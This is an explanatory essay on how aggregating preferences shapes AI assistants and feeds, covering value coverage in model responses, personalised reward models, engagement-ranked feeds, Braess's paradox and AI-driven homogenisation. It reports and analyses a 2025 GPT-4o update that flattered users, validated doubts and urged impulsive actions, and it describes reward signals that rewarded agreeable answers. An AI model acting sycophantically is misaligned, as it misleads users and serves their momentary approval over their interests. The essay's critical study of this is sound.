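Even people with firm preferences can only choose between the responses they are shown. If a café sells only tea and coffee, you can't tell from its sales that every customer would rather have water. No method of combining the customers' choices could correct this, because the choices don't contain that information.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether AI-written responses leave out things that people want by surveying nationally representative samples from five countries, 15,000 people in all. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose one of four responses to each. One was a language model's default response. The researchers prepared the other three, two expressing opposite values and one balanced. The values ranged from tradition and religion to reason and social change on one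 scale, and from economic and physical security to individual autonomy on another.

People's choices varied widely within every country. But 21 language models, given the same prompts in English, almost always produced responses that favoured reason over tradition and autonomy over security. The range of these responses covered only 41% of people's preferences. In 60% to 80% of sets of four responses drawn from one model, no response favoured tradition, or none favoured security, so a rater who wanted such a response couldn't have chosen one.

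Averaging doesn't seem to explain this, because people's preferences clustered around the balanced responses and the models' answers were well away from that centre. A model that matched the average person in the survey would have been more balanced than any of these models usually were. The models also suited some people, so they weren't wrong for everyone.

A simple partial remedy is to ask one model to write four responses that represent diverse values. This raised the share of sets with at least one traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one that favoured security from 30% to 53%. Zhang and colleagues also used such sets to train models towards chosen values. The trained models expressed those values better than the original model in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The figure was close to 50% for models trained on ordinary sets of responses, even sets from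 21 different models. Another AI made the choices in these training experiments, so the results show that models can learn from more varied responses, but not that users were happier with the trained models.

### More than one acceptable answer

A forced choice between responses can also hide agreement. If someone asks when Malaysia became independent, the answer could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A rater who has to pick one date can't record that both are acceptable.

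Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI-written responses to 107 prompts on topics that often come up in Malaysian online discussions. Each prompt had three responses, and three people judged all of them, marking each separately as acceptable or not. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two people accepted two or more of the responses. A method that keeps only the most accepted response would discard the others.

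The 79% figure is about what random judgments would produce. People accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each person had accepted each response at random with a 65% chance, two or more responses would have won a majority on about 80% of the prompts. The count therefore doesn't show that different groups had different reasons for what they accepted. As evidence of such differences, Chua and colleagues rely on people's written reasons, which they say often reflect local, practical or cultural points of view.

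Their data give fairly little reason to worry that one answer can be wrong for everyone. The topics were chosen because they divide Malaysians, yet at least two of the three people accepted the winning response on 106 of the 107 prompts. Across all the prompts, people accepted the winner 89% of the time, and the totals imply that all three accepted it on about 73 prompts. Discarding the other answers may still be a loss, since a user might have liked one of them more.

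### Nobody is average

In *The "Average Man"?* (1952), Gilbert Daniels studied ten body measurements of 4,063 US Air Force personnel and found that not one person was near the average on all ten. *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design* (Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues, 2022) calls the finding "profound yet simple", and people who argue that designing for the average fails everyone often cite it.

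Most of this result follows from multiplying probabilities. Suppose people count as average on a measurement if they are in the middle 30%. If the ten measurements were unrelated, the chance of being average on all of them would be 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. The expected number of such people among 4,063 would be 0.02.

Body measurements are related, since people with long legs also tend to have long arms. Suppose that being average on some measurements therefore raises the chance of being average on the next from 30% to 45%. The chance of being average on all ten is then 0.3 × 0.45⁹, or about 0.02%, and the expected number of such people is still slightly below one. The same multiplication applies to tastes. If users differ in how much detail, humour, caution and other qualities they want, hardly any of them will be near the average on everything.

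A cockpit built for the average pilot can suit most pilots, even if none of them is average. If it works for anyone in the middle 95% on each of ten unrelated measurements, it suits 0.95¹⁰ of pilots, or about 60%. If it works only for the middle 30% on each, it probably suits nobody. The result depends on how much deviation pilots can tolerate, which we can't learn from the measurements alone.

A cockpit that suited nobody would be a unanimity reversal only if some other fixed cockpit suited every pilot better. A larger cockpit would help tall pilots and harm short ones. An adjustable seat could help them all, but that is personalisation. Daniels's finding is therefore a good reason to look for claim 2, the loss from giving everyone the same thing, but it is not evidence for claim 1.

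*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) uses votes from 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI models' answers, to rank the models separately for each user. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was only 0.043, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The paper concludes that the typical user's ranking has essentially no relationship to the overall ranking.

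That conclusion may be too strong. The correlations had a standard deviation of 0.283, and correlations between random rankings of 13 or 14 models would average zero with about the same spread. A ranking built from a few votes is partly random, so we can't tell from these figures alone whether users had unusual tastes or cast too few votes. When the rankings were computed with Elo ratings instead, the average correlation was positive, though the correlations again varied widely between users.

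Other evidence suggests that individual tastes have a good deal in common. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can pick the response that meets a particular user's stated needs. General models with no information about the user got 70% to 75% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Many users want a clear structure and practical advice, so a general model can often satisfy them without such information. A model that received the user's actual criteria got 98% to 99% right, so personalisation can still add a lot.

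### Pooled models against personalised ones

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes the pooled model in terms very close to Kirman's. It likens not distinguishing between users to "postulating a single user whose preferences coincide with the average preference". A developer could instead train a separate reward model for each user, but would have only a few answers from most users and none from new ones.

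*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) tests a compromise between a pooled model and a separate model for each person. The method uses what people's preferences have in common and needs only a few answers to adapt to each person. The paper compares all three approaches using PRISM and a second dataset, Attributes. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, the compromise was 10% to 15% better than the pooled model at predicting which response the user would prefer. Responses chosen with it also beat the original AI's responses more often than those chosen with the pooled model did, by about 10% on PRISM and more than 25% on Attributes. The separate models did poorly because each had too little data to learn from.

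Personalisation helps on average if it draws on other people's data, and can do harm if it doesn't. Even when the average improves, some users can be worse off. Suppose a pooled model correctly predicts 65% of each user's choices, while a personalised one predicts 80% for nine users out of ten and 50% for the tenth. The average rises to 77%, but the tenth user's predictions are now no better than guessing. The people most at risk are probably those whose tastes resemble nobody else's, because other users' data is of little help in predicting their choices.

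Results for separate groups come closer to showing who gains. In the coffee experiment by Brodkey and colleagues, the worst-off group did better when training took account of groups. But the worst-off group may differ between the two training methods, so this doesn't show that every group gained.

Even if every group in a study gained, the result would support only claim 2, because each group would be getting a different system. To test claim 1, researchers could show all the groups the same pairs of responses and look for pairs on which everyone disagrees with the pooled model.

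A developer who wants to avoid making some users worse off could keep the pooled model for each new user until a tailored one predicts that user's choices better. Errors in users' choices increase the number of answers this takes. If people pick the response they prefer only 80% of the time, about two of a new user's first ten answers will misstate that user's preference.

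## Deployed assistants and feeds tuned to aggregate feedback

Companies with millions of users can count which answers those users mark with a thumbs-up, which posts they reply to and which version of an assistant they pick from a menu, instead of relying on hired raters. This feedback comes from the people who use the system, but a click is weaker evidence of what someone wants than a considered comparison.

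### An update that flattered people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

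OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written rules and liked by users. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The thumbs signal had probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

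A made-up example shows how changing the weights can have this effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.76 to 0.56. If it has 70%, the flattering answer wins by 0.71 to 0.66.

Before OpenAI released the update, automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use, so the trials can easily miss a fault that makes people press thumbs-up. None of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user trial, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

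### Was averaging at fault?

If OpenAI had instead trained a separate model for each user on that user's own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users who reward flattery would still have ended up with flattering models. Those models might have flattered even more, because no one else's feedback would have restrained them. The example with two reward signals also works with only one user. So averaging across users wasn't necessary for the fault, though it may have spread flattery to users who never reward it.

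In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes sycophancy as exploiting evaluators' quirks so that responses look preferable without being better.

Whether this was a unanimity reversal (claim 1) depends on what we mean by a preference. The trial suggests that users tended to like the flattering version in the moment, so by that measure the company followed their preferences. But if preferences are people's considered interests, every user may have been better off with the earlier version. Training on feedback would then have produced the same result as Kirman's representative agent, but the error would already have been in each person's thumbs-up before anyone combined the feedback.

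But there is no evidence that the harm was universal. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives figures for how many users preferred each version, and some may have liked the flattering one even on reflection.

OpenAI's update process also resembles voting on one feature at a time, because OpenAI tests many small changes independently and then combines them. But it also tested the combined model and still missed the problem, so testing the changes separately can't be the whole explanation.

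In its first account, OpenAI also wrote that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". This is claim 2, the loss from giving everyone the same thing. OpenAI promised a choice of default personalities, but that wouldn't stop flattery, since people who enjoy it could choose the most flattering one. Its plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction better addresses the fault it described. The company also promised to test for sycophancy, and to block releases over a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

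### Twitter's ranked feed

The gap between what people respond to and what they want is easier to measure on social media, where researchers can ask users about the posts an algorithm chose for them. In 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked tweets by how likely each user was to engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether people wanted to see the tweets this method selected.

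The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the person followed. Each participant judged tweets from both sets, shown in random order. For every tweet, they answered questions that included whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter.

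The table compares the ranked feed with the chronological one. Effects are in standard deviations, which measure how much the average answer differed between users.

| Outcome | Effect of ranking by engagement |
|---|---|
| User wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| User wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
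| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |

If we count "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, tweets averaged 0.53 in the ranked feed and 0.51 in the chronological feed. Political tweets averaged 0.47 in the ranked feed and 0.52 in the chronological one.

Twitter users could switch to the chronological feed, so it was an available alternative. These averages rule out one possible reversal, in which every participant rated the chronological feed's tweets higher, because the overall average then couldn't have favoured the ranked feed.

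A rough calculation suggests that participants were divided over the political tweets, although the average alone is compatible with everyone preferring the chronological selection. If there were no real difference, one this large would arise by chance in about one in 200 studies. With at most 806 people, that implies an average difference of about a tenth of the spread between individuals. If the individual differences followed a bell curve, roughly 45% of participants would have rated the ranked feed's political tweets higher. Some of that spread must be noise, because each person rated only a handful of political tweets.

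Averaging across users probably didn't cause the mismatch on political tweets either. Twitter predicted each user's own engagement, so two people who followed the same accounts could get different feeds. The weights on replies, retweets and other actions were presumably the same for everyone, so averaging could still have played some part. But the more obvious problem is that people reply to things that annoy them. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, which doesn't show that they were glad to have seen its political tweets.

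### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the ten tweets that each person had rated highest. Its average rating was 0.89. This feed was almost guaranteed to look like an alternative that everyone preferred, because the ten highest-rated tweets in a pool can't have a lower average than any other ten. Twitter couldn't have offered it, because it didn't have the ratings. Both feeds were personalised, so the improvement came from asking people what they wanted.

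The new feed had fewer hostile political tweets than Twitter's, but mainly because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. About a third of its political tweets still attacked the other side, as in Twitter's feed. When Milli and colleagues changed the method to rank hostile tweets below equally rated tweets that weren't hostile, the share attacking the other side fell to 17%, and people's ratings were no lower.

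Later research on X found a similar mismatch. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. The "For You" feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. 404 Media reports that the pattern was stronger among Democrats, who replied to posts they disagreed with, which led the algorithm to show them more such posts.

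Participants in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) re-ranked their feeds by choosing which values to promote. The new order had no correlation with the engagement-based order, which means that the original ranking did not reflect the values people chose. If it had ranked posts against those values, the correlation would have been negative.

Researchers at Northwestern University spent two months testing another alternative, a feed that gave less prominence to very frequent posters, made toxic posts less likely to appear and promoted constructive discussion. Northwestern (2026) reports that the feed reduced exposure to toxic content while preserving people's enjoyment of the platform. It may be better for public debate, but since people enjoy it about as much as the existing feed, it isn't one that every user prefers.

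### From one default to many

ChatGPT's users disagreed about its personality in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many found the new model cold, and the backlash forced OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, acknowledged that users had "very different opinions" about the relative strengths of the two models (Northeast Herald, 2025, *Sam Altman addresses GPT-5 backlash*). He concluded that OpenAI needed "more per-user customization of model personality", according to The Independent. In the meantime, he planned to make GPT-5 warmer, but less annoying to most users than GPT-4o.

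In November 2025 OpenAI offered eight styles: default, professional, friendly, candid, quirky, efficient, nerdy and cynical. It also announced a trial of separate controls for warmth, conciseness and emoji (OpenAI, *GPT‑5.1*, 2025). Its stated reason was that style preferences vary between people and even between one person's conversations.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, explained the decision in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million users. Some wanted direct, neutral answers and others wanted empathy, but most wanted both at different times, from a single assistant that adapted to the conversation. Simo wrote that eight styles couldn't cover everyone, but that many people prefer a simple choice to a long list of settings.

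Simo also saw a risk in giving people whatever they ask for. She wrote that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might consider making him always agree with her, but that this would clearly be a bad idea. Personalisation can therefore reduce the loss in claim 2 while making the problem behind the GPT-4o update worse. OpenAI had already found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes increased sycophancy, though it had no evidence that memory generally did so.

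OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models had become warmer and easier to customise. Free users generally couldn't select older models, so the figure probably understates how many people would have chosen GPT-4o. The episode is still evidence of divided preferences, because some people strongly preferred the old model while the vast majority of use had moved to GPT-5.2.

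Some users who preferred GPT-4o disagreed with OpenAI about what was good for them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had added safeguards to newer models, partly to discourage the kind of relationships that some users had formed with GPT-4o. Many of these people had used the model for months and still wanted it, so they weren't reacting to a single flattering answer. A company that puts users' long-term interests above their stated wishes needs some other evidence of what those interests are.

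OpenAI offered users a choice of styles but still had to choose a default. Its *Model Release Notes* describe a more conversational default in January 2026, a more measured tone in February, fewer unnecessary caveats and teasing phrases in March, and fewer long or bullet-heavy answers in May. In January OpenAI also shortened one model's standard thinking time because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. People who wanted slower, more thorough answers could still choose them, so they lost less from a default that suited others better.

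ChatGPT can also adapt to a user without asking them to choose. Its original memory worked mainly when a user gave a clear cue, such as asking it to remember a trip. In April 2025, OpenAI began replacing this system with one that draws on past conversations automatically, partly because the saved notes went out of date. The version released in 2026 builds a written profile of each user. According to The Decoder, the score for taking personal preferences into account rose from 31.4% to 71.3%.

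Personal agents go further and act on what they learn about a user. In December 2026 OpenAI extended its agents, called dots, to subscribers on its Plus plan. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that they will "learn what matters to you" and find ways to help before anyone asks. In one example, an agent detects a price cut on a television the user has just bought and starts a refund request once the user approves. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that dots compete with Meta's Muse.

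OpenAI's announcements about styles and GPT-4o's retirement contain no measurements of whether the changes made users more satisfied. The memory score measures how well ChatGPT takes users' preferences into account, not how satisfied they are with the result. Experiments on personalised models give some reason to expect an average benefit, but they don't show how large it is in these products.

### What it would take to find a deployed reversal

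None of these cases documents a company shipping a default when every group of users preferred an available alternative. The GPT-4o update comes closest, because OpenAI had the earlier version available and soon restored it. To establish a reversal, OpenAI would have to show that every group preferred the earlier version, but its public accounts don't break users down by group.

A well-run trial should reveal such a case even without separate results for each group, because if most people in every group prefer X to Y, most people overall do too. A company could still ship Y if it never tested X, or if its trial measured something other than what users want on reflection, as OpenAI's trial apparently did. It might also knowingly choose Y because it is cheaper or safer.

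Averages can mislead a company that compares two versions when users chose which one to use. Suppose enthusiasts make up 10% of version X's users and 90% of version Y's, and the rest are casual users.

| | Satisfied with X | Satisfied with Y |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 90% | 80% |
| Casual users | 50% | 40% |
| Everyone using that version | 54% | 76% |

Y looks better by 22 percentage points, although both groups are more satisfied with X. This is Simpson's paradox, and it happens here because enthusiasts are easier to please and most of them use Y. Assigning people to versions at random would prevent it by giving both versions about the same mix of users. Comparing people who stayed with GPT-4o with people who moved to GPT-5 would have the same problem.

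To detect a reversal, researchers would therefore need to assign participants at random to the default or the alternative, or have the same participants use both for several weeks. They would then ask which version participants would rather keep, and report the answers separately for each group. They would also need the company's scores for both versions, to check that the aggregate favoured the default.

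Such a study would have to be large. Suppose there are ten groups, and 55% of each prefers the alternative. To have an 80% chance of confirming this in all ten groups at the usual standard of evidence, researchers would need about 1,600 people per group, or 16,000 in total. The Twitter study had 806 participants, only 188 of whom leaned right. Even a positive result would not establish claim 1, because 45% of each group would still prefer the default.

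A company with hundreds of millions of users could run this study, but it would have little reason to publish a finding that its customers preferred something else. Breaking results down by religion, politics or health would also require sensitive personal data. OpenAI's release notes describe changes in tone without reporting results for any group, and outsiders rarely see versions that a company tested and rejected.

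Outsiders can sometimes compare versions that a company has already released. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it did not immediately withdraw the model from developers who used it in their own software, so researchers could have shown people answers from GPT-4o and a newer model side by side. The comparison would have lacked each user's ChatGPT memory and settings, which by then were part of what people were choosing between.

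## When everyone follows the same advice

Advice can help each person who follows it alone but harm everyone when they all follow it (claim 3). The standard example is a road network from a 1968 paper by the mathematician Dietrich Braess. A randomised trial can miss this harm because it changes what some people use and leaves everyone else as they were.

### A shortcut that slows everyone down

Futility Closet's *Braess' Paradox* (2016) gives a version in which 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it. The roads from Start to B and from A to End are wide, and each always takes 45 minutes. Each route has one narrow road and one wide road, so the drivers split evenly and each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

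Planners then open a shortcut from A to B that takes no time at all. Drivers can now use both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones. The first driver to try this needs only about 20 + 20 = 40 minutes, so others follow. Once all 4,000 do it, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80. A lone driver who goes back to an old route takes even longer, 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, as HEGL's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* points out.

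The shortcut is quicker for each driver whatever the others do, because a narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes and a wide one always takes 45. An app that recommends the shortcut to all 4,000 drivers therefore gives each of them correct advice, but each trip takes 15 minutes longer than it did before the shortcut opened.

The shortcut does less harm when fewer people use it. The table assumes that the remaining drivers split evenly between the two old routes.

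| Drivers using the shortcut | Their trip | Other drivers' trip | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 min | 65 min |
| 500 | 45 min | 67.5 min | 64.7 min |
| 1,000 | 50 min | 70 min | 65 min |
| 2,500 | 65 min | 77.5 min | 69.7 min |
| 4,000 | 80 min | – | 80 min |

With 500 users, the average trip is slightly faster than before the shortcut opened. Above 1,000 users it is slower, and above 2,500 even the people who take the shortcut are slower than before. But at every level of use, the shortcut's users are faster than the drivers who don't take it, so a comparison of the two groups would always favour the shortcut.

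### Why a single agent can't show the problem

Suppose one agent controlled all 4,000 cars and wanted the shortest average trip. It would send 500 of them over the shortcut and cut the average from 65 minutes to 64.7. An economist who modelled the drivers as this one agent would recommend opening the shortcut, although real drivers would then take 80 minutes.

Before setting out his four objections, Kirman complains that models with one representative agent are particularly ill-suited to studying unemployment, which he regards as a failure of coordination. A single agent can't fail to coordinate with itself. Similarly, Nagurney and Nagurney (2020) note in *The Braess Paradox* that the paradox occurs on roads only when drivers act independently and don't cooperate.

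Kirman expected economists to reply that they don't use these models to study coordination, so he designed his four objections to hold even if we accept that reply. Claim 3 is part of his wider case against the representative agent, but it is separate from his objection about preferences. He proposed instead modeling different people who deal with one another directly, for example by trading, passing on information or building reputations.

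### What navigation apps do to traffic

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome. Some cars followed routes from a service such as Google Maps or TomTom, and the rest took roughly the fastest route, with random errors to imitate drivers' imperfect knowledge. In heavy traffic, when every car used the same service, the number of road segments in use fell by 4% to 14%, depending on the city and the service.

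In heavy traffic, a navigation service usually reduced carbon dioxide emissions while few drivers used it, but the benefit often shrank as more joined. In Rome, four of the six services eventually raised emissions above the level with no service, by 9.1% for Bing Maps and 2.2% for Google Maps. Results were much better in Milan, where Google Maps and TomTom's services cut emissions by 19% to 22% when everyone used them, apparently because they moved traffic onto major roads that had been fairly empty.

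These simulations show that advice can lose its value as more people follow it, but they don't establish claim 3. The published comparison covers emissions and the spread of traffic, not whether every driver arrived later. The services also chose routes based on typical traffic, so they couldn't divert drivers around a jam as it formed. This may have exaggerated the crowding. Cornacchia and colleagues also cite a Google Maps simulation of Salt Lake City in which the service's routing cut average travel time by 6.5%.

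Coordinated advice might do better still. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a centralised method of choosing routes that cuts the time lost in congestion by up to 30%. But such a method must send some drivers on slower routes. In Braess's network, the best plan gives 3,500 drivers a trip of 67.5 minutes, and any one of them could finish in about 45 by ignoring the app. The app could rotate the faster route among drivers so that everyone averages 64.7 minutes, but on any given day most drivers would still save time by ignoring it.

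### Paying for everyone to leave

Social media may also harm its users by leaving them no good way to avoid it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) tested this with American college students, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. It defines a trap as a product that someone chooses to use but would prefer that nobody used.

Each student put a monetary value on a four-week break from the platform in three situations. In the first, only that student would deactivate their account. In the second, the researchers would also have offered all the other participating students at the university money to deactivate. In the third, the student decided whether to deactivate every participating student's account, including their own, and could demand a payment for this or give one up to make it happen. The students chose repeatedly between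 a break and various sums of money. They knew the researchers might carry out one of these choices, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed if others are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share willing to pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

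Students who didn't use the platforms would have paid more, on average $65 to remove TikTok from their campus and $39 to remove Instagram. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, repeated the experiment with maps apps to check whether students simply disliked phone apps. The students placed a positive value on maps apps, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them. When the researchers asked users who wanted a platform gone why they stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

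The result for Instagram is fragile. The average user would have paid $6 for everyone to leave, but the median user would have needed to be paid $10. The order of the two platforms also reversed when users were asked a simpler question. 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without Instagram, but only 33% of TikTok users said the same about TikTok.

Selection is another problem, because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% would have preferred a world without Instagram, so those who took part were probably more hostile to it than most users. The mass deactivation also never happened. It required two thirds of the students at a university to join, and participants in the Instagram experiment put the chance of that at about 45%.

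### How usage data get the sign wrong

Let u(1) be the value to a student of using TikTok while others use it, and u(0) the value of staying off it while others use it. A world without TikTok has a value of zero. The average user needs $55 to leave alone, and would pay $24 for everyone to leave, so

u(1) − u(0) = $55 and u(1) = −$24, which gives u(0) = −$79.

Compared with a world without TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off, but would be $79 worse off if they alone left, so using it is the sensible choice. Usage data show only that u(1) is greater than u(0), which would also be true if TikTok were worth $55 to its users and had no effect on anyone else. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, earlier studies generally took other people's use as given or assumed that non-users lose nothing. Either approach counts the $24 loss as a $55 gain.

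An experiment that removes TikTok from randomly chosen individuals has the same flaw, because their friends are still on it. Researchers would have to remove it from whole campuses, or ask people how much they would value that outcome. The students may also be choosing sensibly, unlike the Twitter users who replied to political posts they would rather not have seen.

This comes close to Kirman's case, because in both, someone observes a group's choices correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about which situation its members prefer. If every student were in the trap, an analyst who added up the $55 valuations would commit a unanimity reversal by ranking a world with TikTok above a world without it, even though every student preferred the opposite.

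But the causes differ. Kirman's economist goes wrong by treating many consumers as one, and could avoid the error by studying each one's choices separately. Studying one student's use of TikTok wouldn't help, because no student can choose a world without TikTok by closing an account. The students also weren't unanimous, since 40% of TikTok users wouldn't have paid anything for everyone to leave.

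### AI for homework

In a similar experiment with AI tools, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, 2025) asked roughly 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and Britain how much money they would give up to get their child a three-month AI subscription worth $60. The amount rose by more than 60%, or about $11, when the share of other teenagers using AI rose from 20% to 80%.

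Parents might have taken popularity as a sign of quality. Follow-up experiments made this explanation less likely, because information about other teenagers' use had no significant effect on parents' opinion of the product or their support for a ban.

The researchers also told some parents that students with unrestricted access to AI had later done nearly 20% worse on a test taken without it. This warning made those parents expect AI to harm their child's skills, but hardly changed how much they would pay for it. It did make them more likely to prefer that no student used AI (57%, compared with 44% of the other parents).

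This pattern fits claim 3, because a child who avoids AI may fall behind classmates who use it. But the evidence is weaker than for TikTok. Parents could support a ban without giving up any money, and around half didn't support one. When the researchers asked parents who favoured a ban why they still let their own child use AI, only about 20% mentioned falling behind, although that was the most common type of answer.

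### Better stories that are more alike

Advice can also affect other people by making their work less distinctive. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write short stories and gave some of them ideas from a language model. The 600 readers who judged the 293 stories found those with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative. But those stories were also more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone.

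Later research found the same effect on other tasks. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a reanalysis of ideas for toys in which only 6% of the ideas people produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of those people produced alone. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) studied stories and scientific hypotheses. As the share of people using the same AI rose, average quality rose and diversity generally fell. Diversity fell most when people copied the AI's answer, less when the person and the AI both contributed, and less still with closer interaction and a more varied mix of AI models.

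Nguyen and colleagues measure diversity as the average difference between two randomly chosen answers. If 10% of people use AI, both answers come from AI users in only 1% of pairs. That share rises to 25% if half of people use AI, and to 100% if everyone does. Similarity among AI users therefore has little effect on the average when few people use AI, which helps explain why a small trial can miss the problem.

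The effect also depends on what people use AI for. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. The metaphors became more alike when AI supplied the ideas. When AI only refined and explained the writer's own idea, the metaphors did not become detectably more alike, but the wording of the explanations did. AI ideas also raised the ratings of individual metaphors, which gives writers a reason to use AI in the way that reduces variety across the group.

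Some findings don't fit the general pattern. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports that AI agents carrying out whole research projects used diverse methods but got consistent results. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most of the earlier studies it reviews compare text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people, which provides little evidence about people who use AI to improve their own drafts.

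### Does similarity hurt the writers?

Similar stories don't necessarily leave writers worse off, though the review of AI and jobs calls Doshi and Hauser's result a social dilemma. Suppose a story written without AI always earns £6. A story written with AI earns 8 − 4x pounds, where x is the share of writers who use AI, because it loses value as similar stories appear. Writers will take up AI until half of them use it. Both kinds of story then earn £6, so the gains from AI have disappeared but nobody earns less than before.

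Now suppose that AI use also harms writers who avoid it, perhaps because editors receive more submissions than they can read, so that an unaided story earns 6 − 4x. Using AI always earns a writer £2 more, so everyone uses it and earns £4. If nobody used it, everyone would earn £6. In the social media study, Bursztyn and colleagues derive the same condition, that a trap can exist only if the product makes non-users worse off.

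The experiments on writing measure quality and similarity, so they are good evidence that readers may lose variety. Claim 3 requires that writers would be better off if all of them gave up AI. The experiments don't show this because they don't measure what happens to writers who avoid AI.

### Advice that affects only the person asking

Defenders of AI assistants can reply that much of the advice assistants give has no effect on other users. If someone asks how to replace buttermilk in a cake, the cake turns out the same whether or not a million other people got the same answer. When each person's utility depends only on their own actions, and the advice is the best available for each of them, nobody would gain if everyone agreed to ignore it. Claim 3 then cannot be true, however many people use the assistant.

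This reply is correct, but it exempts only particular questions, not whole assistants. The person who asked about buttermilk may next ask for help with a job application. Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs, and each spends an evening using an assistant to improve their cover letter. A better letter raises an applicant's chances if the other letters stay the same. But if all the letters improve equally, the same ten people get the jobs and everyone has lost an evening.

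The reply also covers only claim 3, since an assistant can still give a million people the same bad recipe.

Where users do affect one another, an assistant can sometimes prevent the harm by varying its advice. If it sends everyone in a town to the same quiet café, the café stops being quiet. It could recommend several cafés instead, and most people would have no reason to object. The harm is harder to prevent with homework, because a student who agrees to work without AI may fall behind classmates who use it. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues therefore suggest that schools may need to decide for all their students at once.

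## Where markets and learned systems differ

Kirman's economist and the developer of an AI assistant both replace many people with one set of preferences, but they have different data and use the result differently. The table lists six differences and shows whether each makes a unanimity reversal more or less likely in a learned system than in a market.

| | Market | Learned system | Effect on reversals |
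|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | The representative matches the group's purchases exactly | The reward model matches raters' choices only roughly | More likely, but a better fit helps |
| Data | Economists see total purchases | Developers see direct comparisons | Less likely |
| Role | Economists use the representative to judge policies | Developers train the AI on the scores | More harmful when they happen |
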